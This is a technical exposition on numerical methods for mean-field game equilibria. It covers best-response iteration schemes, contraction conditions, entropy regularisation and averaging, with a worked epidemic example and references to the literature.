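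For a fixed policy, computing the stationary distribution can be hard once the Lipschitz bound L exceeds 1. Yardim and colleagues name contraction (L < 1) and non-expansion (L ≤ 1) as assumptions that avoid the hardness. Under contraction, repeating the update is enough. Under non-expansion, one can average each new distribution with the old one, and a classical result shows that the change per update then shrinks to zero at least as fast as 1/√n. Hard cases exist for bounds arbitrarily close to 1 from above. One can be built from a hard kernel with a large L by letting only a random fraction η of the agents move in each period. The stationary distributions remain the same, but the bound falls to 1 + η(L − 1), which approaches 1 as η shrinks. All changes per period also shrink by the factor η, so the permitted error has to shrink by the same factor for the problem to stay hard.

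## The best response to a frozen population, and why plain iteration cycles

The other half of the loop computes a policy from the population. With μ frozen, the reward r(s,a,μ) and the kernel P(s'|s,a,μ) are fixed tables, and the agent plans as if they will hold forever. Value iteration solves this problem by starting from V = 0 and repeatedly replacing V with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation evaluated at V. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so one more correct digit takes about 22 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and about 229 when γ is 0.99. In each state, a best response then takes an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation.

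Kernel coupling doesn't make any one of these problems harder to solve. But an iterative scheme solves a long sequence of them, each with slightly different tables, and it can converge only if the solutions converge as the tables do. A small change in the tables changes the optimal values only slightly, but it can change the optimal policy abruptly.

### How far the value moves

Let μ and μ' be two populations at distance d = ‖μ − μ'‖. Let V and V' be the optimal values against them, and let δ be the largest difference between V(s) and V'(s) in any state. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the reward for a given state and action changes by at most L_r·d. As before, K_μ·d bounds the change in the next-state probabilities. The value of taking a given action in a given state then differs between the two problems for three reasons:

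- The immediate reward differs, by at most L_r·d.
- The transition probabilities differ, so the two problems average future values with different weights. Adding a constant to V does not affect this difference, because both sets of weights add up to 1. Only the spread of V matters, meaning its highest value minus its lowest, and the two averages differ by at most half the spread times K_μ·d. The spread is at most 1/(1−γ), so after discounting this contributes at most γK_μd/(2(1−γ)).
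- The future values themselves differ, which contributes at most γδ.

The value of the best action cannot change by more than the largest change for any single action. So δ is at most the sum of the three terms, and solving for δ gives

δ ≤ [ L_r + γK_μ/(2(1−γ)) ] / (1−γ) · d.

The same steps without the maximum give the same bound for the value of any fixed policy. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues prove a bound of this form for a fixed policy in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022), which predates the paper with the hardness theorem. For finite horizons, Cui and Koeppl prove that the optimal values are Lipschitz continuous in μ.

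The reward term in the bound is proportional to the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), while the kernel term contains the horizon squared. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times as long and increases the bound per unit of distance from 10L_r + 45K_μ to 100L_r + 4,950K_μ. The reward term grows by a factor of 10 and the kernel term by a factor of 110.

The bound needs the second factor, as a simple example shows. Suppose a job pays 1 per period until the worker loses it for good, which happens with probability h each period, and a worker without a job earns nothing. The job is worth 1/(1 − γ(1−h)). With γ at 0.99, a perfectly safe job is worth 100, and a job with a 1 per cent risk per period is worth about 50. If the crowd instead lowered the safe job's wage by 1 per cent, its value would fall by only 1. The risk lowers the value much more because it recurs every period and a loss ends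 all later earnings. If h is zero at μ and rises with the distance from μ as fast as K_μ allows, the value initially falls exactly as steeply as the bound permits.

The job is an extreme case because the loss is permanent. If agents recover from their losses, the spread of V can be far below 1/(1−γ). Yardim and colleagues bound it by (L_s + L_a)/(1 − γ(K_s + K_a)/2) when K_s + K_a is below 2. L_s and L_a measure how much the reward can differ between states and between actions, and K_s and K_a are the kernel constants from the previous section. This bound stays finite as γ approaches 1, so the effective horizon then enters only once. *Q-Learning in Regularized Mean-field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2020) obtains a bound with the same structure for games whose rewards include a bonus for randomising.

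### The threshold in the epidemic

With the infected share frozen at x, contact carries a risk p = 0.5x per period. The infected always choose contact, and avoiding it forever is worth 0 to the susceptible. Suppose instead that the susceptible always choose contact, and let D be the difference between the value of being susceptible and the value of being infected. The two value equations are

V(susceptible) = 1 + 0.9 (V(susceptible) − pD),

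V(infected) = −4 + 0.9 (V(infected) + 0.1D).

Subtracting the second from the first gives D = 5 + 0.9(0.9 − p)D, so D = 5/(0.19 + 0.9p). Putting this back into the first equation gives

V(susceptible) = 10 (0.19 − 3.6p) / (0.19 + 0.9p).

This is positive exactly when p is below 0.19/3.6, or about 0.0528, which corresponds to an infected share of 19/180, or about 0.1056. Below that share, full contact is the only best response. Above it, the only best response for the susceptible is no contact. At the threshold the two tie, as they do in the endemic equilibrium.

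The optimal value for a susceptible agent is 10 when nobody is infected, 4.7 at an infected share of 0.05, 0.43 at 0.10, and 0 from the threshold onwards. The value is continuous but has a kink at the threshold, where contact drops from 1 to 0. Close to the threshold, the choice of contact therefore has very little effect on an agent's value, but it determines whether the disease spreads or dies out.

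The value is steepest at x = 0, where it falls by about 118 per unit of x. A change in x moves μ by twice as much in the distance ‖·‖, so the value falls by about 59 per unit of distance. The general bound, scaled up to rewards that range from −5 to 1, is 135. Using the true spread at x = 0, 5/0.19 ≈ 26.3, lowers the bound to 0.9 × 0.5 × 26.3/(2 × 0.1) ≈ 59, which the epidemic attains. The spread stays below 50 however patient the agents are, because an infection lasts ten periods on average.

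More patient agents give up contact earlier, and the threshold falls to about 0.055 when γ is 0.99. Stopping value iteration too soon raises the threshold, because k sweeps from V = 0 account for only k periods. After ten sweeps, the computed policy switches at about 0.115 instead of 0.1056.

### A best response that changes must jump

The jump can occur in other games too. Magnino and colleagues prove that if the best response in a game with finitely many states and actions is unique for every μ and continuous in μ, then it is the same policy for every μ. "Best response" here has to mean optimal in every state, since otherwise behaviour in empty states would always prevent the best response from being unique.

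A finite decision problem always has an optimal deterministic policy, so a unique best response must be deterministic. With |A| actions and |S| states, there are only |A|^|S| deterministic policies, and any two are a positive distance apart because they choose different actions in at least one state. As the population moves in a straight line from one distribution to another, a continuous best response cannot jump between these policies, so it must be the same for every population.

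If the reward and the kernel are continuous in μ and the best response is unique at every μ, then the best response is the same at every μ. Along the line between two populations, the value of each action changes continuously, so one action can overtake another only by first equalling it, and at that point the best response is not unique. Therefore, if the optimal policy depends on the population, there is some population at which an agent is indifferent between actions and the optimal policy switches.

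Magnino and colleagues' test set includes a two-state game that meets the conditions of the lemma. Switching states has a cost C, and agents also incur a cost of α times the share of the population in their own state. If C exceeds α/(1−γ), agents never gain by switching, so they all stay where they are, whatever the population distribution. Every distribution is then stationary and therefore an equilibrium. This conflicts with the paper's presentation of the game as a case in which one pass through the loop is a contraction, since a contraction has only one fixed point. The loop is a constant map only if the population is always restarted from the same distribution. How a scheme restarts the population also matters in the epidemic.

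A jump in the policy is harmless for a single agent, because tied actions are equally good and choosing the wrong one near a tie loses almost nothing. In a mean-field game, the policy also changes the population distribution, and two actions that are equally good for the agent can lead to quite different distributions. *Learning in Discounted-cost and Average-cost Mean-field Games* (2019) explains that a convergence proof for a mean-field game therefore needs a Lipschitz continuous policy as well as a Lipschitz continuous value function, while single-agent theory normally needs only the latter. Anahtarci and colleagues call Lipschitz continuity straightforward to establish for the value function but quite challenging for the policy.

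The lemma depends on the action set being finite. With a continuum of actions, the best one can change gradually with μ, provided that the agent's objective is curved enough to have a single, well-defined peak. *Robustness and Approximation of Discrete-time Mean-field Games under Discounted Cost Criterion* (Aydın and Saldi, 2023) assumes this curvature directly. Its agents minimise costs over a convex set of actions, and their objective is strongly convex in the action. A continuum of actions without curvature would not help. If agents in the epidemic could choose any contact level between 0 and 1, they would still jump from one end to the other, because the reward and the risk are both proportional to contact. When the action set is finite, adding an entropy bonus to the reward supplies the missing curvature, but it also changes the game.

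### Three ways to close the loop

The plainest way to look for an equilibrium is to start from some μ₀, compute a best response, let it produce a new population, and repeat. Under kernel coupling this recipe is incomplete, because one still has to decide what the new policy runs against. Given the current population μₖ and a best response π to it, there are three natural choices for the next population μₖ₊₁:

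- **Frozen-kernel iteration** leaves the kernel at μₖ and takes the stationary distribution of the resulting ordinary Markov chain. It solves the linear system μₖ₊₁(s') = Σₛ Σₐ μₖ₊₁(s) π(a|s) P(s'|s,a,μₖ).
- **Self-consistent iteration** takes a stationary distribution of π in the full sense, with the kernel adjusting to the population. It solves the nonlinear equation μₖ₊₁ = Γ(μₖ₊₁,π).
- **One-period iteration** moves the population forward once, μₖ₊₁ = Γ(μₖ,π), and then computes a new best response.

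All three procedures have the same fixed points, which are the equilibria. If μₖ₊₁ = μₖ in any of them, then μₖ is stationary under a best response to itself, which is the definition of an equilibrium. The procedures behave differently away from these points, except that the first two are identical under reward coupling, because the kernel then contains no μ to freeze.

In the epidemic, the best response is full contact when x is below 0.1056 and no contact above it, so each scheme reduces to a rule for a single number:

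| Scheme | Next infected share if x < 0.1056 | Next infected share if x > 0.1056 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-kernel | 5x/(1 + 5x) | 0 |
| Self-consistent | 0.8, or 0 if no infection is left | 0 |
| One-period | 1.4x − 0.5x² | 0.9x |

**Frozen-kernel iteration.** From a start of 0.01, the infected share goes to 0.048, then 0.192, then 0, where it stays. Every positive start ends at 0 in the same way, because the share grows each round until it passes the threshold, and one round of no contact then sends it to 0.

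The scheme has reached the disease-free equilibrium by overshooting the other one. Close to 0, each round multiplies the infected share by almost 5, so the iteration moves away from the disease-free equilibrium unless it lands on it exactly. If one person in a thousand arrives infected whenever the disease has vanished, the infected share cycles through 0.001, 0.005, 0.024, 0.108 and 0 forever.

The existence proof also uses the frozen-kernel map, and shows without iterating that the map has a fixed point. Light also evaluates stationary distributions with the interaction frozen, but his algorithms search for a fixed point by bisection or on a grid instead of feeding each output back in as the next input.

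**Self-consistent iteration.** The scheme again starts with 1 per cent of the population infected. Agents choose full contact, and the infected share settles at 0.8. The best response to 0.8 is no contact, under which the disease dies out. The best response to a healthy population is full contact, which has two stationary infected shares, 0 and 0.8. If the computation of the stationary share starts with no infection, it returns 0 and the scheme stops at the disease-free equilibrium. If it restarts from a small infection each time, it returns 0.8, and the scheme alternates between 0.8 and 0 forever.

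The alternation also occurs when the computation starts from the current population. Magnino and colleagues use self-consistent iteration under the name "pure fixed point", with a fixed number N of population updates per round. After N periods without contact, the infected share is 0.8 × 0.9ᴺ, which is small but positive. Under full contact, a small infection grows by about 40 per cent per period, faster than the 10 per cent decline without contact, so another N periods bring it back. With N = 100, the share alternates between 0.8 and about 0.00002. The disease disappears for good only if N is in the thousands, large enough for the computer to round the remainder to zero.

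Cui and Koeppl's method, with the population subroutine that Yardim and colleagues describe, is also of this kind. The finite-horizon counterpart is the algorithm that Guo and Laurière call pure fixed point iteration. It computes a best response to a whole path of distributions, then computes the path that this policy generates. Guo and Laurière report that this iteration can fail too, partly because a small change in the population can change the best response drastically.

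**One-period iteration.** The infected share climbs from 1 per cent to 0.097 in seven periods, which is still below the threshold. The next values are 0.131, 0.118, 0.106, 0.096, 0.129, 0.116, 0.105 and 0.141, and the share never settles down. A share just below the threshold leads to 0.142, and one just above it leads to 0.095. Any share between these two limits leads to another share between them. Inside this band, one period of full contact is followed by two or three periods of none.

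Averaging over the run doesn't recover the equilibrium either. The long-run average of the infected share is about 0.117, compared with 0.106 in equilibrium, and people choose full contact in about 26 per cent of periods, compared with an equilibrium contact probability of 22.4 per cent.

This algorithm can also describe a society in which everybody looks at today's infection figures, assumes they will never change, and behaves optimally on that assumption.

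Light describes one-period iteration as a common numerical method. Anahtarci and colleagues build on it, as does *Learning in Discounted-cost and Average-cost Mean-field Games*. Yardim and colleagues find the same one-period map in the work of Guo and colleagues (2019), Xie and colleagues (2021) and Zaman and colleagues (2022). Aydın and Saldi also shorten the best-response computation. Each round applies the Bellman equation once, instead of solving it, and then moves the population forward by one period.

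Schemes between one-period and self-consistent iteration apply the population update N times per best response, always continuing from the current population. N = 1 is one-period iteration, and a large N approximates self-consistent iteration. With N = 10, the infected share in the epidemic ends up cycling through 0.083, 0.685 and 0.239. The swings are wide because, with a large N, the population moves far past the point where the current policy stops being a best response before that policy is updated.

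### Why neither equilibrium attracts the iteration

None of the schemes can stop at the endemic equilibrium, because its policy is randomised and none of them produces randomised policies. A solver that must return a single best response normally picks one of the two pure actions. Magnino and colleagues, for example, break ties by taking the first action on the list. Even an iteration that starts exactly at the endemic share therefore leaves it in the next round.

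The narrow band therefore makes the one-period scheme look better than it is. The infected share stays within about 35 per cent of its equilibrium value, but the policies are the same two extremes that the self-consistent scheme alternates between. The exploitability is 10 for no contact and about 13.2 for full contact at an infected share of 0.8. Anyone who stops the run and keeps the last policy will be far from the endemic equilibrium, even if the last population was close to it.

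Computing the best response more finely would not help, because the exact best response itself jumps. It also makes little difference how small the loss from a wrong choice is. At an infected share of 0.10, agents would forgo only 0.43 by avoiding contact, but the best response depends only on which action ranks first, however small the difference.

At the disease-free equilibrium, contact is strictly better than avoidance because an agent who avoided contact for one period would lose 1 and gain nothing. The best response therefore stays the same for all small infected shares, and the iteration reduces to following the population under a fixed policy. A small infection grows under that policy, so the iteration fails because of the population update, not the policy update. The same is true of Light's flipping example, which has only one action.

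Plain iteration works where neither problem arises. Suppose that every agent has a strictly best action at an equilibrium, and that under the resulting policy the population returns to the equilibrium distribution after a small disturbance. Near such an equilibrium the policy never changes, so one-period iteration converges if it starts close enough. Self-consistent iteration reaches the equilibrium in one round if its population computation also starts close enough. Many games may have an equilibrium of this kind, but one cannot tell in advance. Plain iteration can fail even when there are few aggregates. Light finds cycles in standard models of dynamic oligopoly, in which firms affect one another through a single number. Magnino and colleagues recommend always trying plain iteration first, since a game that it solves in a few rounds needs nothing more elaborate.

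## Contraction and entropy regularisation: when repeated best response is guaranteed to converge

Repeated best response converges if one trip round the loop always brings two different populations closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem makes this precise. Suppose a map F sends a closed set of distributions into itself, and some constant κ below 1 satisfies

‖F(μ) − F(μ')‖ ≤ κ ‖μ − μ'‖ for all μ and μ'.

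Then F has exactly one fixed point, and iterating F converges to it from any starting point. After n iterations, the error is at most κⁿ/(1−κ) times the length of the first step. For a mean-field game, the theorem would show that an equilibrium exists, is unique and can be computed by iteration, so the main task is to show that κ is below 1.

### Multiplying the constants of the loop

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Mean-Field Games*, apply the theorem to one-period iteration. They assume three constants:

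- d₁ bounds how far the best response moves per unit of change in the population.
- d₂ bounds how far the next population moves per unit of change in the policy, with the current population fixed.
- d₃ bounds how far the next population moves per unit of change in the current one, with the policy fixed.

If the current population changes by a distance d, the policy changes by at most d₁d, which shifts the next population by at most d₁d₂d. The change in the current population also has a direct effect of at most d₃d. One round therefore multiplies distances by at most d₁d₂ + d₃, and if this is below 1 there is a unique stationary equilibrium and the iteration finds it. (Their distributions record actions as well as states, and they measure distance by how far one has to move the agents, but the argument is the same.)

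Self-consistent iteration leads to the same condition. When d₃ < 1, the stationary distribution moves by at most d₂/(1−d₃) per unit of change in the policy, so the loop contracts if d₁d₂/(1−d₃) < 1, or equivalently d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1.

The constant d₃ plays the same role as L did for a fixed policy. Under kernel coupling it can exceed 1, and then the sum is too large however little the policy responds to the population. Guo and colleagues give a formula for d₃ that includes only the kernel's response to the population and omits the effect of agents starting in different states. If agents never change state, the formula gives 0, but the true constant is 1 because any difference between two populations carries over unchanged to the next step.

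The larger difficulty is d₁, because with finitely many actions, a best response that depends on the population has to jump somewhere, and a map that jumps has no finite d₁. Cui and Koeppl prove a version of this result that allows for ties. It covers any rule that selects optimal policies from a finite list, such as choosing the first optimal action or splitting evenly among all of them. With such a rule, the loop in their finite-horizon games either sends every population to the same population or is not Lipschitz continuous. The theorem of Guo and colleagues therefore covers a finite game with such a rule only if the population does not affect the policy.

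Anahtarci and colleagues object to the assumption for a related reason. They argue that determining whether the loop contracts is the hard part of the analysis, so one should derive contraction from the reward and the kernel instead of assuming it.

The algorithm in *Learning Mean-Field Games* replaces the exact best response with a softmax policy, which gives every action some probability and better actions more. In a repeated advertising auction with ten budget levels and ten possible bids, where rivals' bids affect how fast an advertiser's budget runs down, this version settled after about ten rounds. A version that split probability evenly among the best actions kept fluctuating. If the contraction assumption held for exact best responses, the second version should have settled too, apart from errors in the values it learned from samples. *A General Framework for Learning Mean-Field Games*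 (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2020) also uses smoothed policies and adds an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. *Oracle-free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games along a Single Sample Path* (2022) imposes d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1 on the softmax policy itself, a condition that a game can meet even if its policy responds to the population.

### Where the softmax policy comes from

The softmax policy with temperature λ is exactly optimal when each period's reward includes a bonus λH(π(·|s)), where H(u) = −Σₐ u(a) log u(a) is the entropy of the action probabilities. Entropy is 0 for a policy that always takes the same action and log|A| for one that picks uniformly among |A| actions.

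Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, with the later bonuses included. In state s the agent chooses probabilities u to maximise

Σₐ u(a) Q(s,a) + λH(u).

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so Q(s,a) − λ log u(a) has to be the same for every action. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

u(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ).

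Entropy regularisation with weight λ replaces the ordinary maximum over actions in the Bellman equation with λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). As λ falls to 0, this expression approaches the ordinary maximum and the policy approaches a best response.

The optimal policy is now unique and changes smoothly with the action values. If no action's value changes by more than δ, the action probabilities change by at most δ/λ in the distance ‖·‖. Anahtarci and colleagues derive this from a general duality. The negative of the bonus is strongly convex (it curves upwards at least as much as a parabola), and the maximiser of a linear function minus a strongly convex one is Lipschitz continuous in the linear function's coefficients. Other strongly convex penalties would work equally well.

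Cui and Koeppl also study a shortcut they call Boltzmann iteration. It computes the action values without any bonus and applies the softmax formula to them. The two methods generally have different equilibria, but both smooth the jump.

### A condition in terms of the reward and the kernel

Anahtarci and colleagues work out the constants for stationary discounted games with kernel coupling. They assume that the next-state distributions of two agents differ by at most K if the agents are in different states, by a further 2K if they take different actions, and by a further K‖μ − μ'‖ if they face different populations. A constant L bounds differences in the reward in the same way. The proof then follows a change of size d in the population round the loop:

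- **Population to value.** The action values change by at most Cd, where C = L / ((1−γ)(1−γK/2)).
- **Value to policy.** The action probabilities in each state change by at most Cd/λ.
- **Policy to population.** The new policy shifts the next population by at most KCd/λ, and the new kernel shifts it by at most Kd. Some agents also start in different states, where they face different transition probabilities and follow different action probabilities. This adds at most ½K(1 + C/λ)d.

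The sum is κd, with

κ = (3K/2)(1 + C/λ).

If κ is below 1, there is a unique equilibrium of the regularised game and one-period iteration converges to it.

Raising the temperature λ shrinks only the second factor. However high λ is, κ stays above 3K/2, so the condition can hold only if K is below 2/3. The next-state distributions of any two agents who take the same action must then overlap by at least two thirds, whatever states they are in, so the current state can have only a limited effect on the next one. In the epidemic, K is at least 1.8, the value of K_s found earlier, so the condition fails at every temperature.

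A sharper estimate of the constants could not make the contraction guarantee apply, because the regularised epidemic still has two equilibria and a contraction can't have two fixed points. When nobody is infected, contact is the better action, so the softmax policy chooses it with a probability above one half. Infection can persist whenever that probability exceeds 0.2, so at every temperature there is one equilibrium without infection and another with it. Regularisation removes the jump in the policy, but the kernel still produces multiple equilibria.

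In a finite-horizon game a high enough temperature always works. Cui and Koeppl prove that, when the reward and the kernel are Lipschitz continuous, the loop is a contraction for

λ > |A|(|A| − 1) K_Q K_Ψ / 2,

provided that λ also stays above some fixed positive level. K_Q bounds how fast the action values respond to the path of distributions, and K_Ψ bounds how fast that path responds to the policy. There is no counterpart to d₃ because the starting distribution is given, so the policy alone determines the path. The temperature may have to be very high, since K_Ψ covers all periods and a population update that expands differences can magnify an early change many times before the end.

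The bound is also conservative in easy cases. In the simplest example, agents choose between left and right and pay a penalty equal to the share of agents who chose the same side. Both constants are 1 and there are two actions, so convergence is guaranteed from λ = 1, but in the paper's tests the iteration converged from λ = 0.7.

### Longer horizons and more populations

Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2025), in *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria*, compare the conditions for different horizons under the assumptions of Anahtarci and colleagues. Define

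G = KL / (λ(1 − γK/2)) and B = 3K/2 + G/(2(1−γ)).

For stationary games the condition κ < 1 then reads B + G/(1−γ) < 1. For finite horizons they prove that the loop contracts, whatever the number of periods, if

√γ (√(B+G) + √G) < 1.

The second condition can hold when the first fails. In the paper's example, γ is 0.9833, B is 0.6 and G is 0.01, so the stationary expression is about 1.2 and the finite-horizon one is about 0.87.

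A later reformulation makes the gap easier to understand. Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms*, show that the finite-horizon condition is equivalent to finding a number r for which

(B+G)/r + γG/(1−γr) < 1.

Here the error in period t is divided by rᵗ, so r sets how much weight each period gets. The first term accounts for the effect of the previous period's population, and the second for the effect of later populations, which agents anticipate and discount. At r = 1 all periods count equally and the condition reduces to the stationary one. In a finite-horizon proof, r can take whichever value works best, about 0.90 in the example. A stationary equilibrium has one distribution for all periods, so an error in it is the same in every period and r must be 1.

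For infinite-horizon games with a given starting distribution, Aydın and colleagues find that contraction requires the same condition as in the stationary case if errors in all periods are weighted equally. They also prove that the equilibrium path is unique under different assumptions, which some games satisfy even when the stationary condition fails. Under these assumptions, the finite-horizon equilibria converge to this path as the horizon grows. There could still be more than one stationary equilibrium, because the path is unique only for a given starting distribution and each stationary equilibrium starts from a different one.

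The requirements become stricter when several populations influence one another. Aydın and Başar give each population its own constants, discount factor and temperature, and their test for stationary games is whether a single sum over populations is below 1. If all N populations have the same K, the test can be met only if K is below 1/(N + ½), however high the temperature. This bound is 0.67 for one population, 0.4 for two and 0.18 for five. Aydın and Başar also show that updating some populations more often than others does not relax the condition.

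Contraction results also exist for other settings. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) replaces discounted rewards with long-run averages and measures the distance between value functions by their spread. *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games* (2026) treats continuous time.

### The price in accuracy

An equilibrium of the regularised game is not an equilibrium of the original one, because agents sacrifice some reward for the bonus. The entropy of a policy lies between 0 and log|A| in every period, so for any policy the discounted total of the bonuses lies between 0 and λ log|A|/(1−γ). Let π be optimal with the bonus against a frozen μ, and let π' be any other policy. Write J_λ for the total including the bonus. Then

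J(π;μ) ≥ J_λ(π;μ) − λ log|A|/(1−γ) ≥ J_λ(π';μ) − λ log|A|/(1−γ) ≥ J(π';μ) − λ log|A|/(1−γ).

The exploitability of a regularised equilibrium, which is the most a player can gain by deviating, is therefore at most λ log|A|/(1−γ). The same bound holds for Boltzmann iteration, because the expected action value under a softmax policy is at most λ log|A| below the maximum in each period.

Cui and Koeppl prove that their iteration is a contraction, and so must converge, above some temperature. They prove separately that as the temperature falls to 0, the regularised equilibria become approximate equilibria of the original game with many agents. There is no guarantee that any temperature is both high enough for contraction and low enough for an accurate approximation.

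One can estimate how often the proven guarantees overlap. Under the assumptions of Anahtarci and colleagues, rewards against a fixed population differ by at most 3L, so no policy at all can have an exploitability above 3L/(1−γ). The bias bound tells us something only if it is smaller than this, which means λ log|A| < 3L. Contraction, on the other hand, requires

λ > C · (3K/2)/(1 − 3K/2),

and C is at least L/(1−γ). With two actions, both inequalities can hold only if K is below about 0.19 when γ is 0.9, and below about 0.027 when γ is 0.99. At K = 0.027, an agent's state and action have almost no effect on its next state, so hardly anything remains of the dynamics. For patient agents, the theorem and the bound together therefore cover very few games of interest, although a particular game may behave much better than its worst-case constants suggest.

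### The epidemic at different temperatures

The epidemic with two contact levels is simple enough to calculate the trade-off directly. At an infected share x, let D be the difference in value between being susceptible and being infected, with bonuses included. Contact gives a susceptible agent 1 now and a risk of 0.5x of losing D next period, so its advantage over no contact is

u = 1 − 0.45xD.

The softmax policy chooses contact with probability c = 1/(1 + exp(−u/λ)). The same steps as in the unregularised game give

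0.19D = 5 + λ log[ (1 + exp(u/λ)) / (1 + exp(1/λ)) ],

which determines D and u together. Under self-consistent updating, the next infected share is 1 − 0.2/c if c is above 0.2, and 0 otherwise. This assumes that the computation always restarts from a small infection and so selects the endemic share when there is one.

A higher infected share now lowers contact gradually, and the loop has one fixed point. The loop's slope at that point determines whether the iteration can reach it. A small error shrinks from round to round if the slope lies between −1 and 1, but changes sign each round and grows if the slope is below −1.

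| Temperature λ | Infected share | Contact among the susceptible | Slope of the loop | Exploitability | Bias bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.106 | 0.224 | jump | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.227 | −61 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.256 | −4.8 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| 2.83 | 0.372 | 0.318 | −1.0 | 6.6 | 19.6 |
| 5 | 0.461 | 0.371 | −0.38 | 8.8 | 34.7 |

At λ = 1 the bonus has already doubled the infected share, yet an error still grows almost fivefold each round. The iteration ends up alternating between 0.73 and 0, hardly better than the 0.8 and 0 of the exact best response. It converges only once λ reaches about 2.83, where the infected share is three and a half times its true equilibrium value. An agent could then gain 6.6 by deviating, compared with the 10 that a healthy life of full contact is worth.

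The bias bound is two and a half to four times the actual exploitability in these cases, so it is conservative but still reasonable. It does not directly bound the error in the infected share, so someone who cares more about the epidemic than about the agents' payoffs would need to check that error separately.

Multiplying worst-case constants guarantees convergence only at a much higher temperature. The advantage u falls by at most 11.8 per unit of infected share, the contact probability rises by at most 1/(4λ) per unit of u, and the endemic share rises by at most 5 per unit of contact probability. The product of these bounds is 14.8/λ, which is below 1 only when λ exceeds 14.8. For λ above about 3.3, however, the loop is already a contraction on all the shares it can reach. The product bound is loose because the three worst cases occur at different infected shares.

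One-period updating needs much less regularisation. At λ = 0.05 it settles at an infected share of 0.112 with an exploitability of 0.12, and the endemic equilibrium remains stable under it down to about λ = 0.04. The policy still changes sharply in response to small changes in the infected share, but the population distribution can't change much in one period, since at most a tenth of the infected recover. None of the contraction theorems covers this case, because the disease-free equilibrium is a second fixed point of the same map. Convergence also depends on the disease being slow. If agents changed state faster, one period would move the population closer to the policy's long-run distribution, and the method would behave more like self-consistent updating.

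The conflict between convergence and accuracy therefore depends on the update rule as well as the game. In the epidemic, it is severe under self-consistent updating but almost disappears under one-period updating.

### Ways round the conflict

Lowering the temperature in stages from a high value, starting each stage from the equilibrium found at the last, helps if the only problem is a bad starting point. It does not change the slope at the fixed point, which determines whether the iteration stays nearby. At λ = 2.8, just below the threshold, self-consistent updating in the epidemic drifts away from the regularised equilibrium however close it starts, and ends up oscillating between 0 and 0.66. The temperature can be lowered further with one-period updating, or with a method that solves for the fixed point without relying on its stability.

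Cui and Koeppl propose prior descent, which changes the reference policy of the regularisation instead of the temperature. It replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty of λ times the relative entropy between the agents' policy and a reference policy q, so the optimal policy is proportional to q(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Once the iteration has converged, the resulting policy becomes the new reference, and the process starts again.

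Prior descent is attractive because its bias can vanish at a positive temperature. If the resulting policy equals the reference policy, the penalty is zero, and every action the policy uses must have the same value. In the paper's version of the epidemic, the lowest average exploitability with a uniform reference was about 0.281, and prior descent lowered it to about 0.068. Prior descent also found the exact equilibrium at a fixed temperature in the left-right game and in a version of rock-paper-scissors.

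In the two-level epidemic at a temperature of 7, the infected share is 0.50 after the first outer round, then 0.38, 0.28 and 0.20, and it continues down towards the true 0.106. But self-consistent updating near the true equilibrium is stable only above a temperature of about 6.2. A temperature of 3 is enough in the first round, when the reference is uniform, but becomes too low as the reference improves. The general bound on the temperature also rises as the reference policy becomes more decisive, because it contains the squared ratio of the policy's largest probability to its smallest. Cui and Koeppl therefore keep the temperature constant or raise it from round to round, rather than lowering it.

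The method needs a complete inner iteration each time the reference changes. In the taxi game, where they had to approximate each best response with a neural network, they did not try it because it would have taken too much computation. The uniform policy in this game has an exploitability of about 35, because most states require one specific action, and they found no temperature at which the plain regularised iteration both converged and performed well.

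Another reply is that the bias is not an error. People do not always choose the best action, and economists often model their choices with the same softmax formula. This formula holds exactly if, in each period, every action's value to the agent includes an independent random term from a Gumbel distribution with scale λ. An equilibrium among such agents is a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. On this view, the regularised game is the true one, and λ log|A|/(1−γ) measures its distance from an unnecessary idealisation.

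The argument is convincing when λ is estimated from data on how people behave, but not when it is chosen to make an algorithm converge. At λ = 2.83, infected agents in the epidemic avoid contact 41 per cent of the time, although contact does them no harm and earns them a reward of 1 per period. An epidemiologist would want evidence before accepting that. The formula is also sensitive to how the modeller lists the actions. Adding contact levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 leaves the original game unchanged in substance, but at this temperature it lowers the mean contact of infected agents from 0.59 to 0.54 because they now have more intermediate options.

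## Averaging past populations: damping, fictitious play, and what is lost under kernel coupling

Entropy regularisation stabilises the loop by changing the game. Averaging leaves the game as it is and slows the population down instead. Agents respond to an average of past populations, so one extreme round can no longer swing the next one all the way back. Starting from a guess μ̄₁, round k has three steps:

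1. Compute a best response πₖ₊₁ to the averaged population μ̄ₖ.
2. Compute the population νₖ₊₁ that results when everybody follows πₖ₊₁.
3. Set μ̄ₖ₊₁ = (1 − αₖ) μ̄ₖ + αₖ νₖ₊₁.

Setting αₖ = 1 gives plain iteration. Damped iteration uses a constant weight α between 0 and 1, so a population from j rounds ago counts (1 − α)ʲ times as much as the newest one. Fictitious play uses αₖ = 1/(k+1), which makes μ̄ₖ the unweighted average of the initial guess and every response so far. George Brown introduced it in 1951 for ordinary games, and Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo extended it to mean-field games in 2017.

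The two methods also return different policies. In Magnino and colleagues' version, damped iteration returns the latest best response, while fictitious play returns an average of all the best responses. This difference matters in the epidemic model because its endemic equilibrium needs a randomised policy.

### What a constant weight can and cannot stabilise

Suppose one number describes the population, and let f be the slope of the undamped update at a fixed point. Damping with weight α multiplies a small error by 1 − α + αf in each round. If the update overshoots, f is negative, and any positive α below 2/(1 − f) makes the error shrink. If f is above 1, the factor exceeds 1 for every positive α, so damping cannot stop the error from growing.

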